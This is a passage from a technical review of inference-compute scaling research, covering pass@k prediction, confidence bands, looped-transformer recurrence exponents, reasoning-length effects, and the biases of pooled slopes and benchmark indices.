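The researchers first estimate the difficulties from models they have already tested. They then need only enough attempts from a new model to estimate its ability, and the formula gives p for every question and hence pass@k. On hard questions, where p is small, adding 1 to a model's ability multiplies p by about 2.7. This moves the curve sideways without changing its eventual exponent, much as Brown and colleagues had observed.

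Truong and colleagues tested this method on 12 models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 attempts each. They estimated the questions' difficulties from 8 of the models and predicted the curves of the other 4 from 50 attempts per question. Across 100 random splits of the models, these predictions were nearly always closer to the true curve than conventional predictions were. Model abilities estimated on a 2024 mathematics contest also predicted the curve for the 2025 contest well.

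The comparison is biased towards the new method, however, because the conventional curve used the shortcut of putting observed success rates into 1 − (1 − p)^k. A question with p = 0.01 has a 61% chance of producing no correct answers in 50 attempts, and the shortcut then predicts no success at any k. The team also dropped questions with extremely low success rates because they don't help to distinguish between models, but these questions determine the exponent at large k. Truong and colleagues call the evidence on repeated sampling preliminary. Their method also works only for questions that other models have already answered, so it is of little use for a new and harder benchmark.

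In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) predict the verifier's score in best-of-k selection instead of the pass rate. They assume that the highest scores follow the upper tail of a normal distribution, estimate its mean and standard deviation from a small sample, and calculate the expected maximum of k draws. Under that assumption, the prediction error grows only with the square root of log k, so doubling the number of attempts increases it only slightly. For a normal distribution, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raises the expected best score by about 1.3 standard deviations. However, a higher-scoring answer is not necessarily correct, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the assumed tail is.

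### What a trustworthy curve costs

The methods above give estimates. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, asked how many answers are needed to guarantee a curve's accuracy within the range already measured. Their standard is a band that contains the entire true curve with at least 95% probability, whatever the distribution of answers. A separate 95% interval at each k is not enough for someone who chooses the best k after seeing the whole curve, because chance has often raised the highest point.

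Sarkar and Baichoo's main example uses 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and every k from 1 to 64. A single set of 64 answers per question, or 6,400 answers, gives an unbiased estimate of each point on the best-of-k curve. Guaranteeing the curve to within ±1/32, about three percentage points, takes 192,000 answers with a fixed design based on exact binomial intervals. Sarkar and Baichoo got the same guarantee with an average of 79,133 answers.

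The paired audit needs fewer answers because it separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. If a model always gets half the questions on a test right and the other half wrong, its score will fluctuate when questions are drawn at random, but it will be exactly 50% whenever every question is asked once. In the stored results that Sarkar and Baichoo examined, about three-quarters of the variance at k = 64 lay between questions. Their audit asks every question in each round and runs the rounds in pairs. It measures the remaining variation by how much the outcomes differ between two independent sets of answers to the same question. The audit also stops collecting answers for values of k whose intervals are already narrow enough.

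The answers in this study cost $1.91, compared with $4.61 for the fixed design. With an agent that costs $1 per attempt, the cheaper design would still cost about $79,000 for 100 tasks.

The ordinary bootstrap did fairly well. Its nominal 95% band missed some part of the true curve in 58 of 925 runs (6.3%), compared with an expected 46. If the runs were independent and the true coverage were 95%, chance alone would produce at least this many misses about one time in twenty. The paired audit missed in none of its 3,255 runs, which suggests that its bands are usually wider than necessary. The extra width comes from providing a guarantee that holds for any distribution of answers.

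Even a curve with guaranteed error bounds may constrain the exponent only loosely. In the MMLU-Pro study, pass@k rose from 73.6% to 96.0% between 1 and 64 attempts, so the failure rate fell from 26.4% to 4.0%, an average exponent of 0.45. With bands of ±1/32 around both pass rates, the exponent could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.85, because an error of three percentage points is large when only 4% of the questions remain unsolved. Estimating an exponent precisely requires an error that is small relative to the failure rate, which gets harder to achieve as the model improves.

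Changing how the system chooses its answer has an even larger effect. On the same questions, best-of-k accuracy rose only from 73.6% to 76.7% when the model's own confidence served as the verifier, which gives an exponent of 0.03 for the error rate. A forecaster who applied the pass@k exponent of 0.45 to a system without a reliable verifier would greatly overestimate the benefit of extra attempts.

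### A fixed test or new questions

Sarkar and Baichoo's figure of 79,133 answers concerns the score the model would get on one fixed list of 100 questions if someone repeated the test indefinitely. Uncertainty about that score is the right kind for comparing two systems on the same benchmark, where both get the same hard questions.

Forecasters usually care about questions beyond those tested. Their estimates then include the full variance between questions, which more answers to the tested questions cannot reduce. If three-quarters of the variance lies between questions and accuracy is about 77%, a sample of 100 questions gives a conventional 95% interval of about ±7 percentage points at a single k, even with unlimited answers. Sarkar and Baichoo also give a formula for extending their guarantee to the population from which the questions came. With 100 questions, this extension adds about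 ±20 percentage points to the band for all 64 values of k. Reducing the added width to ±1/32, or about ±3 points, would take about 4,000 questions.

Published intervals for inference curves can measure uncertainty from the sample of attempts, which is estimated by redrawing only the attempts, or from the sample of questions, which requires redrawing the questions. The difference matters most for exponents, because a new sample of questions has different extremes of difficulty. A laboratory that wants to know how fast failures disappear on a general type of problem should therefore use its next thousand attempts on new hard questions, once it has made enough attempts on the old ones to tell which are hard.

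## Experiments with repeated layers and longer reasoning

Repeated sampling runs an unchanged model many times. Researchers can also use more inference compute on a single answer, either by passing each token through the same layers several times or by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning. The evidence on repeated layers is fairly precise because researchers can set the number of passes exactly and train a separate model for each setting. The length of a chain of reasoning is harder to study because the model's output usually determines it.

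### What the recurrence exponent measures

Most looped transformers have three parts. The first few layers, called the prelude, process each token once. A shared block then runs r times, each time on its own previous output. A few final layers, called the coda, turn the result into a prediction. Most designs also feed the prelude's output back into the block before every pass. When Schwethelm and colleagues removed that step from a test model, the model failed to train.

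Their April 2026 study is called iso-depth because every model runs 20 layers per token. Two are in the prelude, two are in the coda, and the other 16 come from passes through the shared block. A model that makes more passes therefore has a smaller block and fewer parameters, but uses almost the same compute. The table leaves out the small layer that feeds the prelude's output back into the shared block.

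| Passes r | Layers in the shared block | Parameters, relative to r = 1 | Effective parameters at φ = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 40% | 58% |
| 8 | 2 | 30% | 46% |

The team trained 116 models on six compute budgets spanning a factor of about 50, and fitted them all with one formula:

L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^α + B/D^β

This is the Chinchilla formula with a new measure of model size. N_once is the number of parameters that run once per token, and N_rec is the number in the shared block. If φ were 1, repeating the block would help as much as adding new layers, and all four designs would have the same loss. At the estimated value of 0.46, a model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

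At each budget, the best looped model had a higher loss than the best ordinary one, by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two passes and 0.09 to 0.12 nats with eight. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

### How firmly the experiments fix φ

The 95% interval for φ comes from a block bootstrap. The team resampled whole groups of runs that shared a budget and a number of passes, rather than single runs, because runs in the same group may deviate from the formula together. The team also refitted φ under other conditions.

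| Data or change | φ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 116 runs | 0.46 | 0.41 to 0.53 |
| Three smaller budgets | 0.44 | |
| Three larger budgets | 0.49 | |
| Models running 18, 20 or 24 layers (240 runs) | 0.47 | 0.44 to 0.49 |
| Truncated backpropagation | 0.38 | |
| Hyperconnections | 0.65 | |
| Loss on factual questions | 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Loss on reading comprehension | 0.71 | 0.55 to 0.85 |

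φ is stable within one recipe. When the team refitted the formula to only the four smaller budgets, α rose from 0.20 to 0.27 and the floor from 1.57 to 1.85, but φ changed by less than 0.01. φ probably changed so little because every budget includes all four designs, so they can be compared directly. The team also trained one ordinary and one four-pass model with about 20 times the compute of the largest budget. The gap between them was 0.061 nats, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 measured for four passes at smaller scales.

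Changing the recipe matters much more. Truncated backpropagation saves about 30% of the training compute per token by skipping part of the parameter-update calculation for the early passes. The team used the saved compute to train on more data, and the loss fell even though each pass became less useful, so a lower φ doesn't always mean a worse model. Hyperconnections, which carry information between passes along parallel channels, lowered the loss and raised φ.

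The exponent also depends on the task. Looped models' performance drops less on reading comprehension than their loss on ordinary text would suggest. The results for mathematics problems and simple reasoning puzzles were too noisy to estimate φ, which is unfortunate because much of the interest in looped models concerns reasoning.

### Linear, power-law and bounded formulas

The bootstrap assumes that the value of a repeated block grows as r^φ, but other researchers have used different formulas. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, counted every repeat as a full set of new parameters, which makes effective size a linear function of the number of passes. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, from September 2026, proposes a bounded formula:

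effective parameters = N + κ₁·N_loop·(1 − e^(−(r−1)/κ₂))

Here N is the model's stored parameter count, and N_loop is the number of those parameters in the shared block. The block can add at most κ₁ times its own size, however many times it runs, and κ₂ sets how many passes it takes to approach that limit.

The paper compares the three formulas on models without experts. It fits each formula to runs with up to eight passes and predicts the loss at 16 passes. In separate tests, it also withholds the largest models and the longest training runs. The table gives the typical prediction errors.

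| Formula | 16 passes | Largest models | Longest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.257 | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Power law | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Bounded | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

The bounded formula predicted all three best. This is good evidence that returns flatten between 8 and 16 passes under that training recipe, but weaker evidence for a hard limit, since the test covered only one doubling and a slowly rising curve might have predicted the results equally well. The paper describes the limit as a property of the formula, not a guarantee beyond the tested range.

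The linear formula's failure is consistent with the results of Prairie and colleagues, who used it to predict the loss of two held-out models to within 1.3% and 0.8%. For the first model, 1.3% of the loss is about 0.04 nats, as large as the entire gap between ordinary and two-pass models in the iso-depth study. The formula's error can also go unnoticed when the number of stored parameters is fixed. If the whole model is looped, (rN)^−x and (r^φ·N)^−α fall equally fast with r whenever x = φα, so a small x can compensate for overvaluing the repeats. Once model size varies too, x must also fit the effect of real parameters, so it can no longer compensate.

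Prairie and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget between passes and tokens when the number of parameters stays the same. The best average number of passes grew as compute to the power 0.40, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.78. The exponents add up to more than 1 because some layers run only once, so doubling the passes less than doubles the compute. For their model with 140 million parameters, they list the best number of passes at six budgets. A straight line fitted to those six points on log-log axes has a slope of 0.44, with a 95% interval of about ±0.19. Part of that width comes from rounding, since the listed values are whole numbers. Even so, with 100 times the compute, the best number of passes would grow by a factor of about 3 at the low end of the interval and 18 at the high end.

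### Why four recurrence counts cannot show saturation

The iso-depth study used 1, 2, 4 and 8 passes. Every formula gives the same answer at one pass by construction, so only the other three settings show the shape of the curve. The power law describes them with one parameter and the bounded formula with two. The table compares the power law at φ = 0.46 with a bounded curve (κ₁ = 2.3, κ₂ = 6) chosen to resemble it. Each entry is the number of times the formula counts the shared block's parameters.

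| Passes | Power law | Bounded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| 8 | 2.60 | 2.58 |
| 16 | 3.58 | 3.11 |
| 64 | 6.77 | 3.30 |

Near the best model sizes, the two curves' predicted losses differ by only 0.001 or 0.002 nats for the models the team trained. The measured losses typically differ from the fitted formula by about 0.010 nats. At sixteen passes, the most this 20-layer design allows, the two predictions would differ by roughly 0.01 nats, so the team would need several runs to detect the difference.

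At 64 passes, r^φ is twice as high as the bounded curve, which reaches 3.3. The interval for φ implies that r^φ is at least 5.5 at that point, so it excludes the bounded curve's value even though the data don't rule that curve out. Schwethelm and colleagues call r^φ an approximation that holds before saturation.

The September paper's bounded law, fitted to its own data, saturates much earlier. For a model without experts, κ₁ is 0.37 and κ₂ is 1.4, so the shared block counts at most 1.37 times, and four passes achieve most of that gain. In the iso-depth study, eight passes made the block count 2.6 times. The two studies therefore give different estimates of the value of repeats, as well as different curve shapes. They used different architectures and training data, and the September models trained on 100 billion to 500 billion tokens, compared with less than 8 billion in the main iso-depth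 runs. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

Saturation also depends on the architecture. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. When such a model repeats a block, a token can reach different experts on each pass and so use new parameters. Under the fitted law, the limit on what repeats can add more than doubles when the model has 16 times as many experts as each token uses.

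### Recursive inference scaling

Alabdulmohsin and Zhai (2025), in *Recursive Inference Scaling*, reached a more favourable conclusion about repeated layers. Their method, RINS, divides a model into two halves and runs the first half several times before running the second once. They compared it with more than 55 other ways of sharing parameters, keeping model size and training compute the same, so models with more passes trained on less data. The ordinary model was ahead early in training, but the RINS models overtook it.

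This is consistent with the iso-depth results, because the two studies gave up different things to add repeats. Schwethelm and colleagues gave up parameters and found that a repeat helped less than new layers, while Alabdulmohsin and Zhai gave up training data. Their longest runs used as much compute as an ordinary 600-million-parameter model would need for 500 billion tokens, or over 800 tokens per parameter. After that much training, the data term in the loss formula is small and most of the avoidable loss comes from the model's limited size, so repeats help more than additional data even if φ is well below 1. This would also explain why smaller models gained more from RINS and why the best number of passes rose with compute.

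Alabdulmohsin and Zhai also fitted a power law with a floor to the loss of 600-million-parameter models as training compute grew, separately for one to four passes. More passes gave a higher exponent and a lower floor. In a noisy fit, a higher exponent usually comes with a higher floor, so the opposite pattern suggests that the improvement is real. However, RINS had no advantage in training models to classify images. Alabdulmohsin and Zhai attribute this difference between language and images to the self-similar structure of language, but comparing two kinds of data can't establish the cause.

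### Extra passes after training

The exponents above compare models trained with different numbers of passes, so they don't predict what happens when a finished model runs its shared block more often. Prairie and colleagues trained models with averages of 2 to 12 passes and tested them with up to 24. The improvement levelled off near the average used in training. The remaining gap shrank exponentially with the number of passes, a different formula from the one for training.

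*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* reports results for a model trained to produce an answer after every pass. Its average score on 14 benchmarks was 36.6% with one pass, 43.0% with two, 46.0% with three, 46.7% with four and 46.9% with five. A power law fitted to the first three scores would have predicted 51% for five passes.

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* reports that the performance of looped models often peaks at a certain number of passes and then collapses. The paper proposes a training method that makes the model's internal state settle as the passes continue.

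### Longer chains of reasoning

Theoretical work gives good reason to expect longer reasoning to help on some problems. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that certain problems require steps that depend on one another, which parallel work cannot efficiently replace. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes tasks based on whether points in a network are connected, where one long chain of reasoning has an exponential advantage over many short ones.

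A maze shows how such an advantage can arise. If the route has 20 forks and each wrong turn soon reaches a dead end, a chain long enough to backtrack needs to try at most 40 turns. A short chain that guesses at every fork without backtracking succeeds about once in a million attempts. With 30 forks, the long chain needs at most 60 turns, while the short one succeeds about once in a billion attempts. The advantage of sequential reasoning depends on the problem's length, so no fixed pair of exponents for sequential and parallel compute can describe it.

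Accuracy can also fall as chains of reasoning get longer. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They collected 50 answers to each of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and sorted the answers to each problem by length. On average, accuracy rose with length to a peak, then declined. Multiplication showed the same pattern for numbers of 7 to 11 digits. The model nearly always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits, whatever the length of its reasoning, and nearly always failed with more than 12.

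No single exponent can describe a curve that rises and then falls. The local slope is positive before the peak and negative after it, so the slope of a straight line fitted to all the points depends mostly on which lengths were sampled.

The extra reasoning may not have caused the decline in accuracy. Marjanović and colleagues compared answers to the same contest problem, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the result. But the model chose when to stop, and an attempt that starts badly may run longer because it is failing. Suppose 70% of attempts find a good approach and finish within 5,000 tokens with 90% accuracy, while the rest start badly, take 15,000 tokens and reach 20% accuracy. Stopping every attempt at 5,000 tokens would then reduce overall accuracy from 69% to 63% if the unfinished attempts all failed. Marjanović and colleagues suggest both that failing attempts run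 longer and, more harmfully, that the model finds the right answer and then rejects it. They warn against reading their results as evidence against using more compute at inference.

A better test is for the experimenter to set the length of the reasoning. Marjanović and colleagues did this on primary-school mathematics problems by cutting the model off after a fixed number of tokens and making it answer. Without a limit, the model used 1,388 tokens on average, and they could remove nearly half of its output without much loss of accuracy. The last part of the reasoning therefore added little on easy problems, but the experiment doesn't show whether forcing the model to continue would help on hard ones.

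Comparing different tasks is even less reliable. Petty and colleagues (2026) asked reasoning models whether strings of symbols obeyed a given grammar, and varied the difficulty by changing the size of the grammar and the length of the string. As the tasks became harder, the models used fewer reasoning tokens and moved from working through an algorithm to guessing. Plotting accuracy against tokens across these tasks would therefore mix the effects of reasoning and difficulty.

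Controlled tasks can produce clean power laws, but the exponent still depends on the task. *Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?* (2026) used artificial logic problems with an adjustable number of reasoning steps. The compute needed to train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, followed a power law in the number of steps, with an R-squared above 0.99. The exponent varied with the kind of logic, which ranged from simple if-then rules to problems with "and", "or", "not" and "for all".

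### An exponent from twelve problems

Small samples can make the difference between sequential and parallel reasoning look much clearer than it is. Suppose a model solves 11 of 12 problems (92%) with one long chain of reasoning and 8 of 12 (67%) by voting among several short ones. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 62% to 99.8% for the long chain and 35% to 90% for voting, so they overlap between 62% and 90%.

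Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both methods were equally good. The p-value is about 0.32 if the two scores are treated as independent. If both methods faced the same 12 problems, the right test uses only the problems that exactly one method solved. The p-value is then 0.25 if the long chain solved everything that voting did, and 0.375 otherwise. If the true success rates were 92% and 67%, a team would need about 45 problems per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

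An exponent is harder still to estimate. Suppose the score rises from 8 to 11 out of 12 when the model reasons for twice as long. Errors fall from four to one, so the error rate is inversely proportional to the square of the length, which gives an exponent of 2. One more error at the longer length would have changed the exponent to 1, and one fewer would have made it infinite. Again treating the scores as independent, a rough 95% interval for the exponent runs from −0.9 to 4.9. Narrowing the interval to a width of 1.5 would take about 185 problems at the same error rates.

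An estimated exponent of zero for parallel attempts would be just as uncertain. If voting solves 8 of 12 problems with both two and eight attempts, the estimate is 0, but the interval is about ±0.8. An exponent of 0.5 is well inside that interval and would mean that four times as many attempts halve the errors.

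## Slopes drawn through published results from many sources

A test of twelve problems provides little information about an exponent, and few outsiders can afford thousands of runs on the newest models. Forecasters therefore often draw a line through results published by others. They read points off companies' charts, copy scores from leaderboards, or match a database of scores with a database of training compute. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* is a typical example. It combines AI models' time horizons, taken from a graph by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. The slope was 0.694, so models with ten times the training compute completed tasks about five times as long.

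These plots rarely use a direct count of operations as the input. Most companies keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to guess it. For inference, the available figures are usually tokens or dollars, but a token takes more computation in a larger model, and its price falls as hardware and software improve. The choice of unit alone can change the exponent. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For any output that rose over that year, the exponent would be 1.6 times as high if the input were raw computing capacity instead of the capacity to run agents.

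### Slopes read from company charts

OpenAI's 2024 chart for o1 plots accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest against reinforcement learning compute in one panel and inference compute in the other. The compute axes had no numbers, but Ord judged in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that each covered almost exactly two orders of magnitude, and a later version of the chart with relative numbers confirmed this. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% that way would take a 10,000-fold increase.

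Ord found the same inference slope, 30 percentage points per decade, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of the AIME and for a group of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. Ord added a line with the expected slope to each chart and judged by eye whether the points roughly followed it, a method that gives no standard error.

Converting accuracy to the odds of a correct answer turns these slopes into rough power-law exponents. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a 16-fold gain. If that takes 100 times as much inference compute, the exponent is 0.60, and if it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, the exponent is 0.30. In a chart from the launch of OpenAI's o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which gives an exponent of 0.33 and roughly supports the second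 figure.

The readings assume that the points lie on the steep middle part of an S-curve. Ord acknowledges that some combinations of model, method and test level off below 80% or have a different, often worse, slope, and that the pattern is most common on tests that need a lot of reasoning. The figure for reinforcement learning also depends almost entirely on OpenAI's curves, because other companies keep theirs confidential. Ord adds that GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 to reach the same scores, as the rule would predict if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning. But OpenAI has not published that number, and GPT-5 may have improved in other ways.

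The slope for training depends heavily on which compute the analyst counts. In one of Ord's examples, compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold, from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text). Total training compute rises by only 9%, or 0.037 decades. If accuracy rises by 15 points, the slope is 15 points per decade of reinforcement learning compute but about 400 points per decade of total training compute. For a similar reason, Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* warns against adding the two kinds of compute together. At the time, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing only four- to fivefold a year.

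### Trading training compute for inference compute

Before reasoning models existed, researchers had already estimated how much inference compute could replace training compute. According to Ord, a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson both found that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more training. That is 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training.

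In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the same exchange rate in data on recent models. The author did this work as a fellow with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on large training runs. The scores and token counts came from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and most of the training compute figures came from Epoch AI.

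For each of four benchmarks, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by number of tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each band. In every release period, the averages rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Ruiloba Portilla then drew a separate curve for each half-decade band of training compute (a factor of about 3). On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this as an exchange rate of 1.4 decades (a factor of 25), but the two token counts differ by only 1.2 decades (a factor of 14).

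| Estimate | Measure of inference | Decades of inference per decade of training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones; Villalobos and Atkinson, as Ord reports them | compute | 1.5 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, as Ruiloba Portilla reports them | compute | 1 to 2 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA-Diamond, as stated | tokens | 1.4 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA-Diamond, from the token counts | tokens | 1.2 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, long-context reasoning | tokens | about 1 |

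Newer data from Epoch AI give another rough figure. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding that an ordinary model needs ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model on certain tests. Ord estimates from Epoch's data that reasoning training let one model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Together these imply that 1.5 orders of magnitude more tokens can replace one order of magnitude more training compute, although part of the gain came from the reasoning training itself.

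The agreement is weaker than it looks because the estimates use different units. If the models with ten times the training compute were about three times as large, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, each of their tokens would take about three times as much compute. The smaller models would then need 14 times as many tokens but only 4.5 times as much inference compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise measure of compute, and that errors in the training estimates are large enough to affect the exchange rate.

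Ord combines the exchange rate of 1.5 with the slope for reinforcement learning to estimate that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. The same calculation gives a 10,000-fold increase with an exchange rate of 1 and a 100,000,000-fold increase with a rate of 2.

Averaging the ten best runs in each band makes bands with few runs look worse, even if their models are equally good. In a band of only ten runs, this average is just the band's average, but in a band of 100, it is typically about 1.7 standard deviations higher than the band's average. If runs with very large token counts are scarce, this effect alone could produce part of the plateau. Each band also contains different models, so the curve doesn't show what would happen if one model used more tokens.

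A cleaner comparison in the same analysis uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one per tenfold increase in tokens, but the smaller one gained more on the tau2-bench test. Each slope comes from only two points, one at low and one at high reasoning effort, which is too few to tell how much of the difference is noise.

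### How pooling creates a steeper slope

A pooled fit can give a slope that is wrong for every model in it. Suppose model A scores 0 and 0.2 at log10 budgets of 0 and 1. Model B comes out later, uses better methods and larger budgets, and scores 1.0 and 1.2 at log10 budgets of 2 and 3. Each model gains 0.2 per tenfold increase in budget, but the least-squares line through all four points has a slope of 0.44 and an R-squared of 0.93.

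The pooled slope is a weighted average of two slopes. One is the slope within each model, 0.2. The other is the slope between the two models' average points, (0.5, 0.1) and (2.5, 1.1), which is 0.5. The weights are the shares of the variation in budgets that lie within and between models, here one-fifth and four-fifths:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44

If the scores are logarithms of some output, these slopes are exponents. Giving model B 1,000 times more compute would then raise its output 4-fold, but the pooled line predicts a 21-fold increase.

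More data of the same kind would make the wrong slope look more certain. With four points, the 95% interval is about ±0.37, wide enough to include 0.2. With ten evenly spaced budgets for each model over the same ranges, the pooled slope would be 0.47 with an interval of ±0.04, which excludes 0.2.

Pooling can also bias the slope downward. If model B had reached its scores at log-budgets of −1 and 0, because it used tokens more efficiently, the pooled slope would be −0.4, even though both models improve with more compute. Fitting a separate intercept for each model and one shared slope removes this bias, giving a slope of 0.2 in both cases. But this requires at least two budgets per model, and leaderboards often list only one.

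### Putting different tests on one scale

Pooling results from different tests adds a further difficulty, since 60% on one may be a greater achievement than 90% on another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a common scale with a formula like the one Truong and colleagues used for single questions:

score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, like θ and z in that formula. The extra parameter α determines how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ(x) is the S-curve 1/(1 + e^−x). On a hypothetical test with D = 2 and α = 2, GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, would score 31%, while GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 79%.

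The method can compare two models that were never scored on the same test, provided other models connect them. If A and B were scored on one test, and B and C on another, B's results link A and C. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Because adding a constant to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, they set the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to zero. They also set its α to 1, which fixes the size of the units. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a continuously updated version with different units. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the index's record in November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2.

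A single overall score still hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software tests alone. Ho and colleagues also expect their method to overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have scored well on them yet. When a model had several results on one test, they kept the highest, which favours models that people tested in more ways.

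The index's error bars also depend on technical choices. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that this version depends on the value used to replace perfect scores, which must be slightly below 100% because an S-curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* (2026) describes a version with four kinds of capability. Four of its ten fitting runs settled on a second solution, which moved the forecast dates for AI matching human groups by a few months to years.

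A common scale doesn't remove the pooling error, as Ho and colleagues' own estimates show. They modelled capability as k·ln F + b, where F is training compute and b represents the quality of the algorithms. They first estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, each containing four models with the same training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. When they fitted one line to all models with compute estimates, k rose to 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.24. They had expected this bias, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. With the larger k, they attribute more of the progress to compute, so their estimate of annual gains in algorithmic efficiency falls from about 6-fold to 2.7-fold.

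Changes in the training recipe can outweigh differences in pre-training loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the others but scored only 137. A line from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 therefore shows capability rising as loss falls, while a line from GPT-4.5 to o3 shows capability rising as loss rises.

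The exponent of 0.694 for time horizons has the same problem, because it compares models from different years. Suppose training compute grew 4.5-fold a year while algorithms became six times as efficient each year, and the same proportional gain in either had the same effect on time horizons. Compute alone would then have an exponent of 0.32. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit of capability, and multiplying this by 0.168 gives an exponent of 0.62 instead. Ten times the compute would lengthen time horizons about 2-fold with an exponent of 0.32 and about 4-fold with 0.62.

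### Differences between sources

If several sources each give a slope, a random-effects model allows for real differences between them. It treats the slope from source i as

bᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average slope across all possible sources, uᵢ is the real difference between this source's slope and the average, and eᵢ is the estimation error. The variance of u is τ², and the variance of eᵢ is the squared standard error from that source's own fit, SEᵢ². Each slope gets a weight of 1/(τ² + SEᵢ²), and the standard error of the weighted average is one over the square root of the summed weights. Adding data within a source shrinks SEᵢ but not τ, so with m sources the standard error of the average cannot fall below τ/√m.

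Leaving out τ can give one source far too much weight. Ruiloba Portilla estimated how fast the cost of running a fixed set of tests fell, separately for models above different score thresholds. The median decline was 73-fold a year. The average weighted by 1/SE² was 32,000-fold, but dropping one threshold reduced it to 27-fold. Adding the same τ² to every variance would have evened out the weights and reduced that threshold's influence.

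Three or four sources contain little information about τ. The usual method estimates τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance of the slopes, and sets the estimate to zero if the result is negative. The table shows how unreliable this estimate is. The second column gives the 95% interval for τ, as a multiple of its estimate, when each source's own error is negligible. The third gives the chance of an estimate of zero when τ is as large as each source's standard error.

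| Sources | Interval for τ | Chance of estimating τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate | 39% |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 times | 32% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 times | 12% |

Ho and colleagues' three Llama families have slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.042. If none of this spread is estimation error, the 95% interval for τ, the standard deviation of true slopes across families, is 0.022 to 0.26. With only three values, the t multiplier is 4.30, so the 95% interval for the average slope is 0.06 to 0.27. The 95% prediction interval for a new family's slope is −0.04 to 0.37, which includes zero.

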